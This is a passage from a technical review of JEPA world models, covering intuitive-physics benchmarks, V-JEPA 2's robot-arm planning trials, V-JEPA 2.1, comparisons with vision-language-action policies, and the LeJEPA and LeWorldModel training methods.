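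Garrido and colleagues concluded that predicting in a learned representation space is enough to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics, without any built-in knowledge of objects. *Rethinking JEPA* (September 2025) supports part of this. It describes models trained with a frozen target encoder that did about as well as V-JEPA 2 models trained on the same data and budget, so the moving-average target encoder, at least, is not essential. In the same comparison, V-JEPA scored 89% to 92% on IntPhys, depending on its size, below the 98% Garrido and colleagues reported.

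For each property, the team gave every model whichever number of past frames produced its best result, and described the scores as the best each model could achieve. A model using the same number of frames for every property would probably score lower, which is one reason to read the highest scores with caution.

### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA had nearly solved IntPhys, so FAIR built a harder test. For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) used a video game engine to make 1,416 realistic videos with shadows, complex backgrounds and, in many of them, a moving camera. Objects often disappear from view for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

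Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible only with the obstacle, and rolling straight on only without it. Since each motion is possible in one video and impossible in another, a model cannot succeed by preferring one kind of motion.

Three people rated the plausibility of each video, and Bordes and colleagues used the majority verdict. The table compares the people with models of the time. On the main set, each model's score is its best over a range of settings, often a dozen. On the held-out set, each score comes from a single run.

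| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

On the held-out set, V-JEPA 2 ranked 97 of 172 pairs correctly. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twenty. The comparison also favors the video models, which only had to pick the impossible video from each pair, while people and language models judged one video at a time. The video models scored closer to chance when Bordes and colleagues also tested them on single videos. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and several generations have followed, so their scores don't show what current language models can do.

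Bordes and colleagues think memory accounts for part of the drop in performance from IntPhys. If an object stays behind a wall for longer than the clip the network receives at once, nothing in the input shows that the object ever existed, so the network could fail without having learned anything wrong about physics. But memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the models also did badly with a fixed camera, the setting closest to the older benchmarks.

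FAIR released two other benchmarks at the same time. MVPBench pairs nearly identical videos that have different answers to the same question, and CausalVQA contains questions about causes and about what would happen if something changed. Both require answers in words, so they can test a video encoder only when it is attached to a language model.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) at New York University repeated the IntPhys 2 test and got 52% for V-JEPA 2. Following a suggestion by Garrido and colleagues to train on what infants see, they also trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorial videos scored 54%.

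This result fits poorly with LeCun's view that much early learning comes from watching, but does not refute it. The recordings are a small sample of what a child sees, and because V-JEPA 2 barely passes the test, a score of 50% is little evidence about the data. Su and colleagues suspect that children also learn by relating what they see to their own movements, which these recordings do not include.

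### What a surprise score can show

The two videos in a matched pair differ only in the physical event, so a high score is evidence that a network has learned some regularity about objects. The score depends only on which video had the larger error. Errors of 0.50 and 0.51 count as correct, just as errors of 0.1 and 0.9 do. Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame and found that the curves for possible and impossible videos were nearly alike, so a little noise could decide which average was higher. A network can also rank the videos correctly while predicting both badly, but a planner needs accurate predictions.

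A model's surprise can also come from a part of the video unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the place and time of each violation and measured prediction error only there. In one example, three of four V-JEPA models had a larger error at that place for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this may be because an object was moving there in the possible video but was absent from the impossible one, in which case making an object vanish can make a video easier to predict.

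For one V-JEPA model, they compared this local measure with the usual average over the whole picture on 150 pairs of videos. The two disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. The model was an early checkpoint that got fewer than half the pairs right on either measure, and by the end of its training the two agreed on about 89% of pairs. The measures also gave different results for the V-JEPA that Su and colleagues had trained on children's recordings, which scored about 80% on tests of continuity with the whole-picture average and 54% with the local measure. On the same tests, FAIR's larger V-JEPA rose from about 68% with the average to 73% with the local measure, which suggests that its surprise did come from the violation.

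Researchers can also test whether a network reacts to violations of physics or to any sudden change. *LeWorldModel* (2026) altered simulated scenes by moving an object instantly to a random place or, for comparison, changing its color, which is just as abrupt but leaves the object's motion intact. Moving the object consistently raised surprise.

### Generative video models

Garrido and colleagues attributed V-JEPA's success to predicting representations instead of pixels. But the only pixel predictor they tested, VideoMAEv2, was trained to fill in hidden patches, not to continue a video. Cosmos-4B is a fairer comparison because it is trained to predict the future. Nvidia built it to generate video, and it predicts in the compressed space of an autoencoder, which must keep enough detail to rebuild the frames. As the IntPhys 2 table shows, Cosmos-4B scored 85.4% on the original IntPhys, close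 to V-JEPA 2's 87.2%. A model can therefore score well on that test without learning to discard unpredictable detail as a JEPA does.

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *LikePhys* (2025) proposes an equivalent of the surprise score for these models. The method adds the same noise to a possible and an impossible video and checks whether the model removes it more accurately from the possible one.

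In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process of three diffusion models backward, from a finished video to noise. They recorded each network's internal values along the way and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use them to tell possible videos from impossible ones. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes on the best model, WAN-1.3B, were right 81.3% of the time, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the diffusion models' compressed input did no better than chance, so the information must arise in the network that removes the noise.

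Probes and surprise scores measure different things. The probes were trained on labeled examples of impossible videos, whereas V-JEPA's surprise score uses no labels. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) also probes V-JEPA 2 layer by layer to find where physical information appears. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that such probes show that a variable can be decoded from a network, but not how the network organizes it. For example, the diffusion models can generate videos that violate the same physical laws that the probes detect. Esmati and colleagues also cite evidence that larger video generators still fail at simple mechanics outside their training data and imitate the most similar training example.

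## V-JEPA 2 and planning on real robots

With V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, FAIR added the robot actions that V-JEPA lacked and tested the full process, from training on internet video to controlling a robot arm, for the first time. The team trained an encoder on video alone, then trained a second network to predict how a robot's movements change the camera's view, and used that network to plan the movements of two real arms.

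### Stage one: a million hours of video

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept V-JEPA's method of hiding most of a clip and predicting the representation of the hidden part, but scaled it up. The training set grew from 2 million videos to 22 million, the encoder from 300 million parameters to a billion, and the training run from 90,000 steps to 252,000. In the last phase, the researchers also raised the resolution and lengthened the clips from 16 frames to 64, or about 16 seconds. Together these changes raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%.

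Most of the video came from YouTube. The team cut it into 316 million scenes and kept the 115 million that most resembled four smaller collections, two of which were Kinetics and Something-Something v2. They also trained directly on unlabeled clips from those two collections. None of the test videos were in the YouTube pool, but the encoder learned from video the team had chosen for its resemblance to the tests.

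V-JEPA 2 reached 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a benchmark for recognizing motions. InternVideo2, a video encoder trained partly on text, scored 69.7%. The extra training video explains little of V-JEPA 2's result. At 600 million parameters and under the same test procedure, the original V-JEPA scored 74.3% and V-JEPA 2 scored 74.0%. Reaching 77.3% took a larger encoder, higher-resolution images and longer clips. On ImageNet, V-JEPA 2 scored 83.8% at 600 million parameters, up from 80.0% for the original, but ImageNet pictures now made up a quarter of its training samples.

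The team also tested prediction on Epic-Kitchens-100, a set of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view. A small classifier had to guess what the cook would do one second later. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, against 27.6% for the best earlier model. The classifier did nearly as well without V-JEPA 2's predictor, using only the encoder's description of what had already happened. Assran and colleagues concluded that the test depends mostly on understanding the scene and much less on forecasting. Accuracy dropped sharply when the classifier had to guess further ahead.

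### Stage two: adding a robot's actions

For the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). The data came from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people remotely controlling a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research. After discarding clips shorter than four seconds, the team had a little under 62 hours from about 23,000 recordings, including both successful and failed attempts.

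Assran and colleagues call this video unlabeled because they used no task descriptions, rewards or marks of success. But the recordings include the gripper's position in every frame, and the predictor learned about actions from that data. The video runs at four frames per second, and an action is the change in the gripper from one frame to the next, written as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open.

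The encoder turns each frame into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell, about 360,000 in all. From the frames, gripper positions and actions so far, the predictor computes the next grid. For a clip of 16 frames with true representations $z_1, \dots, z_{16}$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \|\hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1}\|_1 + \|\tilde z_3 - z_3\|_1$$

In the first term, each prediction $\hat z_{k+1}$ starts from real frames. In the second, the predictor starts from frame 1, predicts frame 2, and then uses that prediction to predict frame 3, giving $\tilde z_3$. This trains the predictor to tolerate its own errors, though only over two steps.

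To see what the network had learned, the team trained a separate decoder that turns representations back into pictures. They ran the same arm movements through the predictor twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. The predicted cup moved with the arm in the first run and stayed where it was in the second. A planner needs this distinction because it compares the predicted results of actions before the robot takes them. In another sequence, the predicted cup ended up slightly lower than the real one because small errors had accumulated across frames.

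### One planning cycle

A person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into $z_k$ and the goal photograph into $z_g$.
2. The planner draws 800 random candidate actions from a bell curve centered on "do not move".
3. The predictor computes the representation that each candidate would lead to, given $z_k$ and the gripper's state, and the planner measures its distance from $z_g$, which is the candidate's energy.

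4. The planner keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest energy, moves the center of the bell curve to their average, sets its width to their spread, and draws 800 new candidates.
5. After 10 such rounds, the arm carries out the action at the center of the curve. The camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.

Steps 2 to 4 are the cross-entropy method. Suppose the gripper needs to move 5 cm to the right, and the first round draws moves of −8, −3, 1, 4, 7 and 10 cm. The planner is not given the correct distance, but the predictor gives the lowest energies to 4 and 7. Their average is 5.5 with a spread of 1.5, so the next round might draw 3.9, 4.8, 5.3, 5.9, 6.6 and 7.4. The best two are now 4.8 and 5.3, which puts the center at 5.05. The method needs a way to score candidates but no gradients, so it can work with any predictor.

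The same procedure works on sequences of actions, but in the trials it planned only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues found this sufficient because each photograph was close enough to the current scene that moving toward it was always right. Longer plans also worked reasonably well but took more time.

The movement with the lowest energy doesn't have to be the right length if it is in the right direction. In one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 cm along one axis, and the energy was lowest at about 5 cm along the same axis. The arm can still reach the target by covering half the remaining distance after each new observation. The team also capped every movement at about 13 cm because the predictor had seen few larger ones in training.

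### The robot trials

Assran and colleagues ran the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings. They collected no data there and did not train the model for any particular task. Each arm had one uncalibrated, low-resolution color camera.

In three simple reaching tasks, the gripper came within 4 cm of its target every time and got closer with each step. In the harder tasks, the robot had to grasp a cup or a box, move it to a new position while holding it, or pick it up and place it somewhere else. The team ran 10 trials of each task in each laboratory, varying the object's position and the arm's starting pose.

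For comparison, the team used Octo, a 2024 robot policy trained by imitation on more than a million recorded robot episodes. They trained it further on all of Droid and gave it the same kind of goal images.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, lab 1 | Octo, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp the cup | 70% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
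| Grasp the box | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Move while holding the cup | 90% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Move while holding the box | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick up and place the cup | 80% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Pick up and place the box | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Over the six tasks with an object, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 77 of 120 attempts and Octo in 25. With 20 attempts per task, the gap on grasping the cup (13 successes against 3) is too large to be luck, but the gap on moving the box (15 against 14) could easily be. V-JEPA 2-AC was still far from reliable, failing to grasp the box in three out of four attempts. To grasp the box, the gripper had to open wide enough to fit around it, whereas to grasp the cup, it had to put one finger inside the rim.

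The table shows that the robot placed the box 65% of the time but grasped it only 25% of the time, which looks odd because it cannot place a box it has not grasped. A likely reason is that it got more help with picking and placing. For that task, the team supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching on schedule whether or not it had succeeded. It therefore had more time and guidance than in the grasping task. The photographs also meant that a person had already broken the task into parts, which is the job LeCun gave the configurator.

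The team also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Nvidia's Cosmos, a video generator, which bears on LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and trained on 20 million hours of video. The team trained it further on Droid to take actions as input, then planned with it using the same cross-entropy method and graphics card. In the second laboratory, Cosmos reached a position 80% of the time and grasped the box 20% of the time, the same as V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the cup in 60% of trials and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 50%.

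Planning each action took about 4 minutes with Cosmos and about 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. At those speeds, planning a pick-and-place of 18 actions takes more than an hour with Cosmos and just under 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. The difference per candidate is larger still, because the team evaluated only 80 candidates per round with Cosmos, compared with 800 with V-JEPA 2-AC. V-JEPA 2-AC scored 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, or one every 2 milliseconds, while Cosmos took about 300 milliseconds per candidate.

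That is strong evidence for the practical half of LeCun's argument, that a planner can search much more widely if it doesn't have to generate a video of every option. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Cosmos considered a tenth as many candidates, which may have lowered its success rate, and the team says nobody had previously reported using it for robot control. Cosmos also generates video in a compressed space, and its predictions were compared with the goal in that space, so the test compared two kinds of representation more than it compared representations with raw pixels.

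### Camera position, goal images and long tasks

In the paper, "zero-shot" means working in a new place without further training, but the team did choose the camera position by hand. They tried several positions and used one that worked well for every experiment. The position matters because the predictor has to infer from the image alone which way "left" or "forward" is for the arm, and the robot's base is often out of view.

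To measure the problem, the team moved the camera around the table between about 35 and 85 degrees from the base of the robot. At each position the arm made 200 random movements, and the team compared each one with the movement the model inferred from the images before and after. The movements were about 5 cm long and the average error was about 1.6 cm. Nearly all of the error was a rotation that grew almost in proportion to the camera angle. A robot could correct for this by first making some random movements and calculating the rotation, but Assran and colleagues did not do so in the trials. It is unknown whether Octo and Cosmos would have performed better with another camera position.

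The goal had to be a photograph, which is awkward outside a laboratory, where people would rather say what they want than stage a picture of it. Assran and colleagues see a possible route to spoken goals in another experiment, in which they connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. Although the encoder had been trained without text, the combined model answered questions about videos with 84.0% accuracy on PerceptionTest, the best result then reported for a model of its size. A robot would still need a way to turn a sentence into a target that the planner can measure distance to.

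Long tasks are the most serious limit, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Without the intermediate photographs, pick-and-place requires planning several steps ahead. If the final image shows the cup on the right with the gripper beside it, a planner that looks one step ahead would move the empty gripper to the right. The gripper has to go left first to fetch the cup, even though this temporarily makes the scene match the final image less closely. The team names models that predict at several time scales as a promising remedy, which is the hierarchical JEPA of the 2022 paper.

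Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* tells the public that the model "accomplishes tasks like reaching, grasping, and pick-and-place". The trials support this claim for a cup on a table, with a well-placed camera and three goal photographs to follow. The objective included only the distance to the goal image, so the trials offer no evidence on safety. The closest thing to a safeguard was a cap on the size of each movement, which the team added to help the predictor.

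### V-JEPA 2.1

The grasping failures stemmed from information the encoder had discarded. In *V-JEPA 2.1* (March 2026), Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues colored each patch of an image according to its V-JEPA 2 representation. Patches from the same object should have had similar colors, but the pictures were noisy and fragmented. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder also did badly at identifying which object each pixel belongs to and at estimating depth.

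They suspected the loss. V-JEPA 2 compares predictions with targets only for the hidden patches, so nothing rewards the network for describing the visible ones faithfully. It can use them to store a summary of the whole scene instead. The remedy was to add an error term for the set $C$ of visible patches:

$$L_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \lambda_i \|\hat s_i - s_i\|_1$$

Here $\hat s_i$ is the prediction for visible patch $i$ and $s_i$ is the moving-average encoder's representation of that patch. The weight $\lambda_i$ depends on the patch's distance from the hidden regions. A strong uniform weight is harmful because the network can satisfy this term by copying its input.

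The table shows how an encoder with 300 million parameters performed as the researchers added one change after another. The score for object outlines is the average overlap with the correct regions, so higher is better, while lower is better for depth.

| Version | Object outlines (ADE20K) | Depth error (NYUv2) | Motions (Something-Something v2) | Objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 22.2 | 0.682 | 72.8% | 82.2% |
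| + loss on visible patches | 33.8 | 0.474 | 62.5% | 72.6% |
| + loss at several layers | 38.6 | 0.463 | 72.1% | 80.8% |
| + 142 million images instead of 1 million | 40.8 | 0.418 | 72.6% | 81.6% |
| + separate input layers for images and video | 41.4 | 0.415 | 72.6% | 81.6% |
| + 2 billion parameters | 47.1 | 0.365 | 76.1% | 84.8% |
| + final phase at high resolution | 47.9 | 0.307 | 77.7% | 85.5% |

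The first change greatly improved outlines and depth but lowered the scores on both recognition tests by 10 points. Applying the loss to the encoder's intermediate layers as well as its last layer restored nearly all of those points. The finished model more than doubled V-JEPA 2's score on outlines but was barely better at recognizing motions than the best V-JEPA 2 (77.7% against 77.3%).

These results complicate the case for letting an encoder discard detail, because the training loss did not distinguish unpredictable leaves from the edge of a cup. V-JEPA 2 discarded some of the spatial detail that a gripper needs. Recognition tests did not reveal this, since a model can name an action without knowing exactly where the cup's rim is.

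On real Franka arms in a new environment, the new encoder raised the grasping success rate by 20% over V-JEPA 2-AC. Given the earlier model's success rate with the cup, that amounts to one or two more successes in ten attempts. TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) explains that earlier models misjudged depth, so the gripper closed too early, or opened on the way and dropped the object. Depth may be only part of the reason, because Zholus and colleagues, in the later RoboJEPA work, saw the same dropping with small predictors but not with large ones.

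Mur-Labadia and colleagues also used the encoder for navigation, where a model has to predict how the view changes as a vehicle or robot moves toward a goal image. Their model produced the most accurate paths yet on Tartan Drive, a set of off-road driving recordings. TechTalks reports that planning time fell from over 100 seconds to 10.6 seconds because the model needed 8 internal simulation steps, compared with 128 for the earlier method.

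### Planning against imitation

Most of the effort in robot learning has gone into vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to output motor commands by copying demonstrations, usually ones in which a person steered the robot by remote control. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", the model outputs the next movements without simulating their consequences, which corresponds to Mode-1 in the 2022 blueprint.

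LeCun and his colleagues write in the V-JEPA 2 paper that they expect this approach to fall short because VLAs have no explicit predictive model and do no planning when they run. They call it "unclear" whether VLAs can produce behavior missing from their demonstrations. VLAs also need large amounts of high-quality demonstrations and can learn only from successful ones. LeCun makes a similar argument about self-driving cars.

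Failed attempts are bad training data for plain imitation, since a robot that copies a dropped cup learns to drop cups, but a predictor learns just as much from them as from successes. V-JEPA 2-AC needed only 62 hours of robot data partly because it could learn from failures, and partly because its encoder had already trained on a million hours of video.

The trials barely tested whether imitation fails at new behavior. The planner worked in a new room, but its tasks were reaching, grasping and placing, which are what people mostly do when they steer a gripper around a table. The comparison was also limited by the choice of Octo, which is not built on a large vision-language model, whereas π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T N1 (2025) are. The paper cites both among recent imitation systems and grants that such systems show "increasingly good generalization",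 but the trials included neither. Every task was specified by a photograph, so the trials also did not test following instructions in words, which is what VLAs do best.

VLAs are also criticized for being slow, and LeCun's objection to generating one token at a time has some force here. Lee (2026) explains in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, a preprint from the company SLING AI, that a model which writes each number of each movement as a token needs one pass through the network per token, so sixteen movements of seven numbers each take 112 passes. Google's RT-2, an early VLA, therefore makes only one to five decisions a second. But V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds per decision, at least 16 times longer than RT-2. Newer imitation policies generate a stretch of movement at once and run at 30 to 100 steps a second. π0 works this way and keeps its large vision-language model, so a VLA does not have to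 generate its output one token at a time.

In 2022, LeCun anticipated that planning would take a lot of computation and proposed training a fast policy to imitate the planner. Assran and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which a policy trained inside the world model gives the search a good starting point. They say imitation and planning could be combined.

Much of the work since has combined JEPAs with VLAs, usually without the search. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) adds a frozen video JEPA's representations to existing VLAs, on the argument that ordinary image encoders lack the knowledge of how scenes change that a policy needs. VLA-JEPA trains a VLA to predict future representations as well as actions. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds what its title calls "world-action models" on V-JEPA's predictive representations. If this line of work continues, the most widely adopted part of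 FAIR's program may be the encoder rather than the planning agent it was meant to serve.

Lee's own system shows how much performance developers can lose when they drop the language model. It uses a small JEPA predictor to forecast the next state and a second network to generate the movements. It has fewer than 20 million trainable parameters and makes a decision in 10 to 14 milliseconds on a laptop-class chip. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks in simulation, it succeeded in 40.0% of 200 attempts with two cameras and 10.5% with one. Lee reports that earlier policies did better on the same tasks and does not claim to compete with them. The figures come from a single training run, and the system does not search over actions, so they are not evidence for or against planning.

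The evidence through 2026 supports the claim that a planner with little robot data can beat one older imitation policy at simple tasks in an unfamiliar room. It does not support a prediction that VLAs will fail. A fair test of that prediction would give a current VLA and a JEPA planner the same arms and a task that neither had seen in its robot data, with time limits strict enough for the planner's 16 seconds per action to affect the result.

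## LeJEPA and LeWorldModel: training without collapse

FAIR's image and video models rely on a moving-average target encoder that receives no gradients. This usually prevents collapse, but theorists understand only partly why. According to *LeWorldModel*, such training does not generally minimize a well-defined loss. The V-JEPA 2 team avoided the problem in its robot work by freezing the encoder, so it could not learn from the robot's recordings. PLDM, a world model that LeCun co-developed, learns its encoder and predictor together, but its VICReg-based loss has seven terms and six weights to tune.

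In *LeJEPA* (November 2025), Randall Balestriero and LeCun compared the search for safeguards against collapse to "a game of Whac-A-Mole" and proposed a single penalty with a mathematical justification. Both listed FAIR as an affiliation, Balestriero alongside Brown University and LeCun alongside New York University (NYU).

### Why the embeddings should be Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun concluded that a frozen encoder's embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution with a bell curve of the same width in every direction, if a linear classifier fitted to them is to work well whatever the task.

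Suppose each embedding has two numbers whose variances add up to 2. Label noise makes the fitted weight for each number uncertain, in proportion to 1 divided by that number's variance. If both variances are 1, the total uncertainty is $1 + 1 = 2$ units. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, it is $1/1.9 + 1/0.1 \approx 10.5$. Both encoders hold the same information, but a developer needs about five times as many labels to use the one with unequal variances equally well.

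Non-Gaussian distributions can also have equal variances, so the case for a Gaussian rests on a separate argument about methods that predict a label by averaging the labels of nearby examples. Balestriero and LeCun prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the isotropic Gaussian gives these methods the smallest bias among all distributions with the same total spread. Both arguments concern the worst case over all possible tasks, including unrealistic ones.

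### SIGReg on a small example

Testing directly whether points in hundreds of dimensions follow a Gaussian distribution is too slow for training. Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg) instead projects the batch onto random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. This approach relies on a 1936 theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold, which shows that two distributions are identical if their projections onto every line are identical.

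For numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the test Balestriero and LeCun chose compares an average of waves with the value that a standard bell curve would give:

$$T = N \int \Bigl|\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{itx_j} - e^{-t^2/2} \Bigr|^2 w(t)\, dt$$

The weight $w(t)$ is larger for small values of $t$, and SIGReg is the average of $T$ over the directions. If the numbers are symmetric around zero, the average of the waves is the average of $\cos(t x_j)$.

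The table gives the squared gap inside the integral at $t = 1$, where the target is 0.607, for the three encoders from the VICReg example. The values are for a hypothetical batch of 256 images, with 64 at each of the four listed positions.

| Embeddings | Direction (1, 0) | Direction (1, 1)/√2 | Direction (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at (0, 0) | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Half at (1, 1), half at (−1, −1) | 0.004 | 0.203 | 0.155 |
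| A quarter at each of (±1, ±1) | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The second encoder's two numbers are always equal, so every image lands on zero in the last direction. The average cosine there is 1, far from the Gaussian value of 0.607. A Gaussian batch of 256 images would show a gap of about 0.0025 by chance, so the first two encoders clearly fail. The third looks acceptable at $t = 1$, but at $t = 2$ its gap in the direction (1, 0) is 0.30, because its outputs form four clumps instead of a smooth cloud. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 17 values of $t$ and 1,024 directions, with new directions at every training step.

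If the third encoder adds the product of its two numbers as a third number, VICReg does not penalize the redundancy, but SIGReg does. Projected onto (1, 1, 1)/√3, a quarter of the images land at 1.73 and the rest at −0.58, which is too lopsided for a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun show that if SIGReg checked only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, LeJEPA would become VICReg as the number of directions grows.

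### LeJEPA's loss and results

LeJEPA cuts each image $n$ into $V$ crops, a few of them large. Let $z_{n,v}$ be the embedding of crop $v$, let $\mu_n$ be the mean embedding of the large crops, and let $B$ be the number of images in the batch. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{BV}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|\mu_n - z_{n,v}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathrm{SIGReg}(z_{1,v},\dots,z_{B,v})$$

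The single weight $\lambda$ balances agreement between crops against the Gaussian shape, and Balestriero and LeCun suggest setting it to 0.05. LeJEPA needs no moving-average copy of the encoder, stopped gradient or predictor network, and its code is about 50 lines long. Because the image version has no predictor and no hidden blocks to fill in, it is closer to VICReg than to I-JEPA.

The method trained reliably on very different networks. About 50 designs from eight families all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, the best frozen encoder reached 79%, about the same as I-JEPA's 79.3%. The next table shows the average accuracy of encoders trained on ImageNet when tested on eight other image collections. The last column is for a later version of I-JEPA with randomized position signals.

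| Labels per category | LeJEPA (304 million parameters, 100 passes) | I-JEPA (632 million, 300 passes) | Improved I-JEPA (632 million, 300 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 30.2% | 32.1% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| All | 79.5% | 78.5% | 80.7% |

By these averages, LeJEPA does about as well as I-JEPA with half the parameters and a third of the training passes. They do not support Balestriero and LeCun's claim to "consistently outperform" I-JEPA.

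LeJEPA's training loss is also a better guide to model quality than I-JEPA's. The rank correlation between training loss and later accuracy was about 85%, and close to 99% after a correction for $\lambda$, so developers can compare training runs without labels, which helps in fields with little labeled data. Balestriero and LeCun used LeJEPA to train small networks from scratch on 11,000 galaxy photographs. These networks classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which had learned from very large collections of ordinary photographs.

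### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel (March 2026) applies SIGReg to the kind of model a planner needs. Lucas Maes of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Quentin Le Lidec of NYU led the work with Damien Scieur of Mila and Samsung, LeCun and Balestriero. None of the five lists Meta as an affiliation. The encoder turns each frame into $z_t$, the predictor takes $z_t$ and an action $a_t$, and both train together from pixels on the loss

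$$L = \|\mathrm{Pred}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $Z$ is the batch of embeddings. Gradients flow through both sides of the first term, so without the second the encoder would collapse.

LeWorldModel has about 5 million parameters in its encoder and 10 million in its predictor, and it trains on one GPU in a few hours. It represents each frame with 192 numbers, compared with about 360,000 in V-JEPA 2-AC. Because this representation is so small, planning with the cross-entropy method takes under a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, a world model that uses the frozen DINOv2 encoder.

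On Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time, DINO-WM 92% and PLDM 78%. These are averages over three training runs, each tested on the same 50 episodes, so the lead over DINO-WM is about two episodes in 50. LeWorldModel also did best on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated 3D robot arm, perhaps because its encoder had already been trained on about 124 million images. The team always took the goal from later in the same recording as the starting state, 25 steps ahead on Push-T, so the tests cover only short tasks with goals that the agent can certainly reach.

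LeWorldModel did worse than both rivals on the easiest task, moving a dot from one room to another through a door. The team suspects that SIGReg is the cause, because it spreads the embeddings over 192 dimensions when the dot's position needs only two. But in the team's own tests, a linear probe recovered the dot's position from LeWorldModel's embeddings as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem may be in the predictor or the search.

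The embeddings also lacked some information a robot needs. In the cube task, a linear probe recovered the cube's position almost perfectly, but its predictions of the gripper's rotation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true values, compared with 0.83 for a probe on DINO-WM's embeddings.

The team presents $\lambda$ as the only setting that needs tuning, and success on Push-T stayed above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2. But other choices mattered as much. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, cut success from 96% to 78%, and using a larger predictor cut it to 87%. Adding a loss for reconstructing the image lowered success to 86%, which supports LeCun's argument against training world models to predict pixels.

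Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, on driving. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, a paper from NYU and AMI Labs co-authored by LeCun, they trained several JEPA world models on recorded drives and had each planner choose a trajectory, given a future camera image as its goal. LeWorldModel was fast but planned poorly, while models on frozen encoders planned well but took more than a minute per scene. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a frozen DINOv3 encoder instead of learning one from scratch, but kept LeWorldModel's regularizer, SIGReg, to train a small network that compresses the encoder's output. This model planned about 100 times faster than the other frozen-encoder models and scored 23.7 points higher than LeWorldModel on a 100-point driving scale, averaged over 12,146 scenes. Their training table lists a batch size of 8 for LeWorldModel and 128 for their own model, which may account for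 part of the gap because SIGReg works poorly on small batches.

Researchers with no tie to LeCun have also adopted LeWorldModel's loss. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, uses it to train a model that predicts the result of a whole skill, such as stacking a block, in one step. The simulated robot received the positions of the blocks directly, so the model did not have to learn them from images.

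### Does a JEPA recover the true state of the world?

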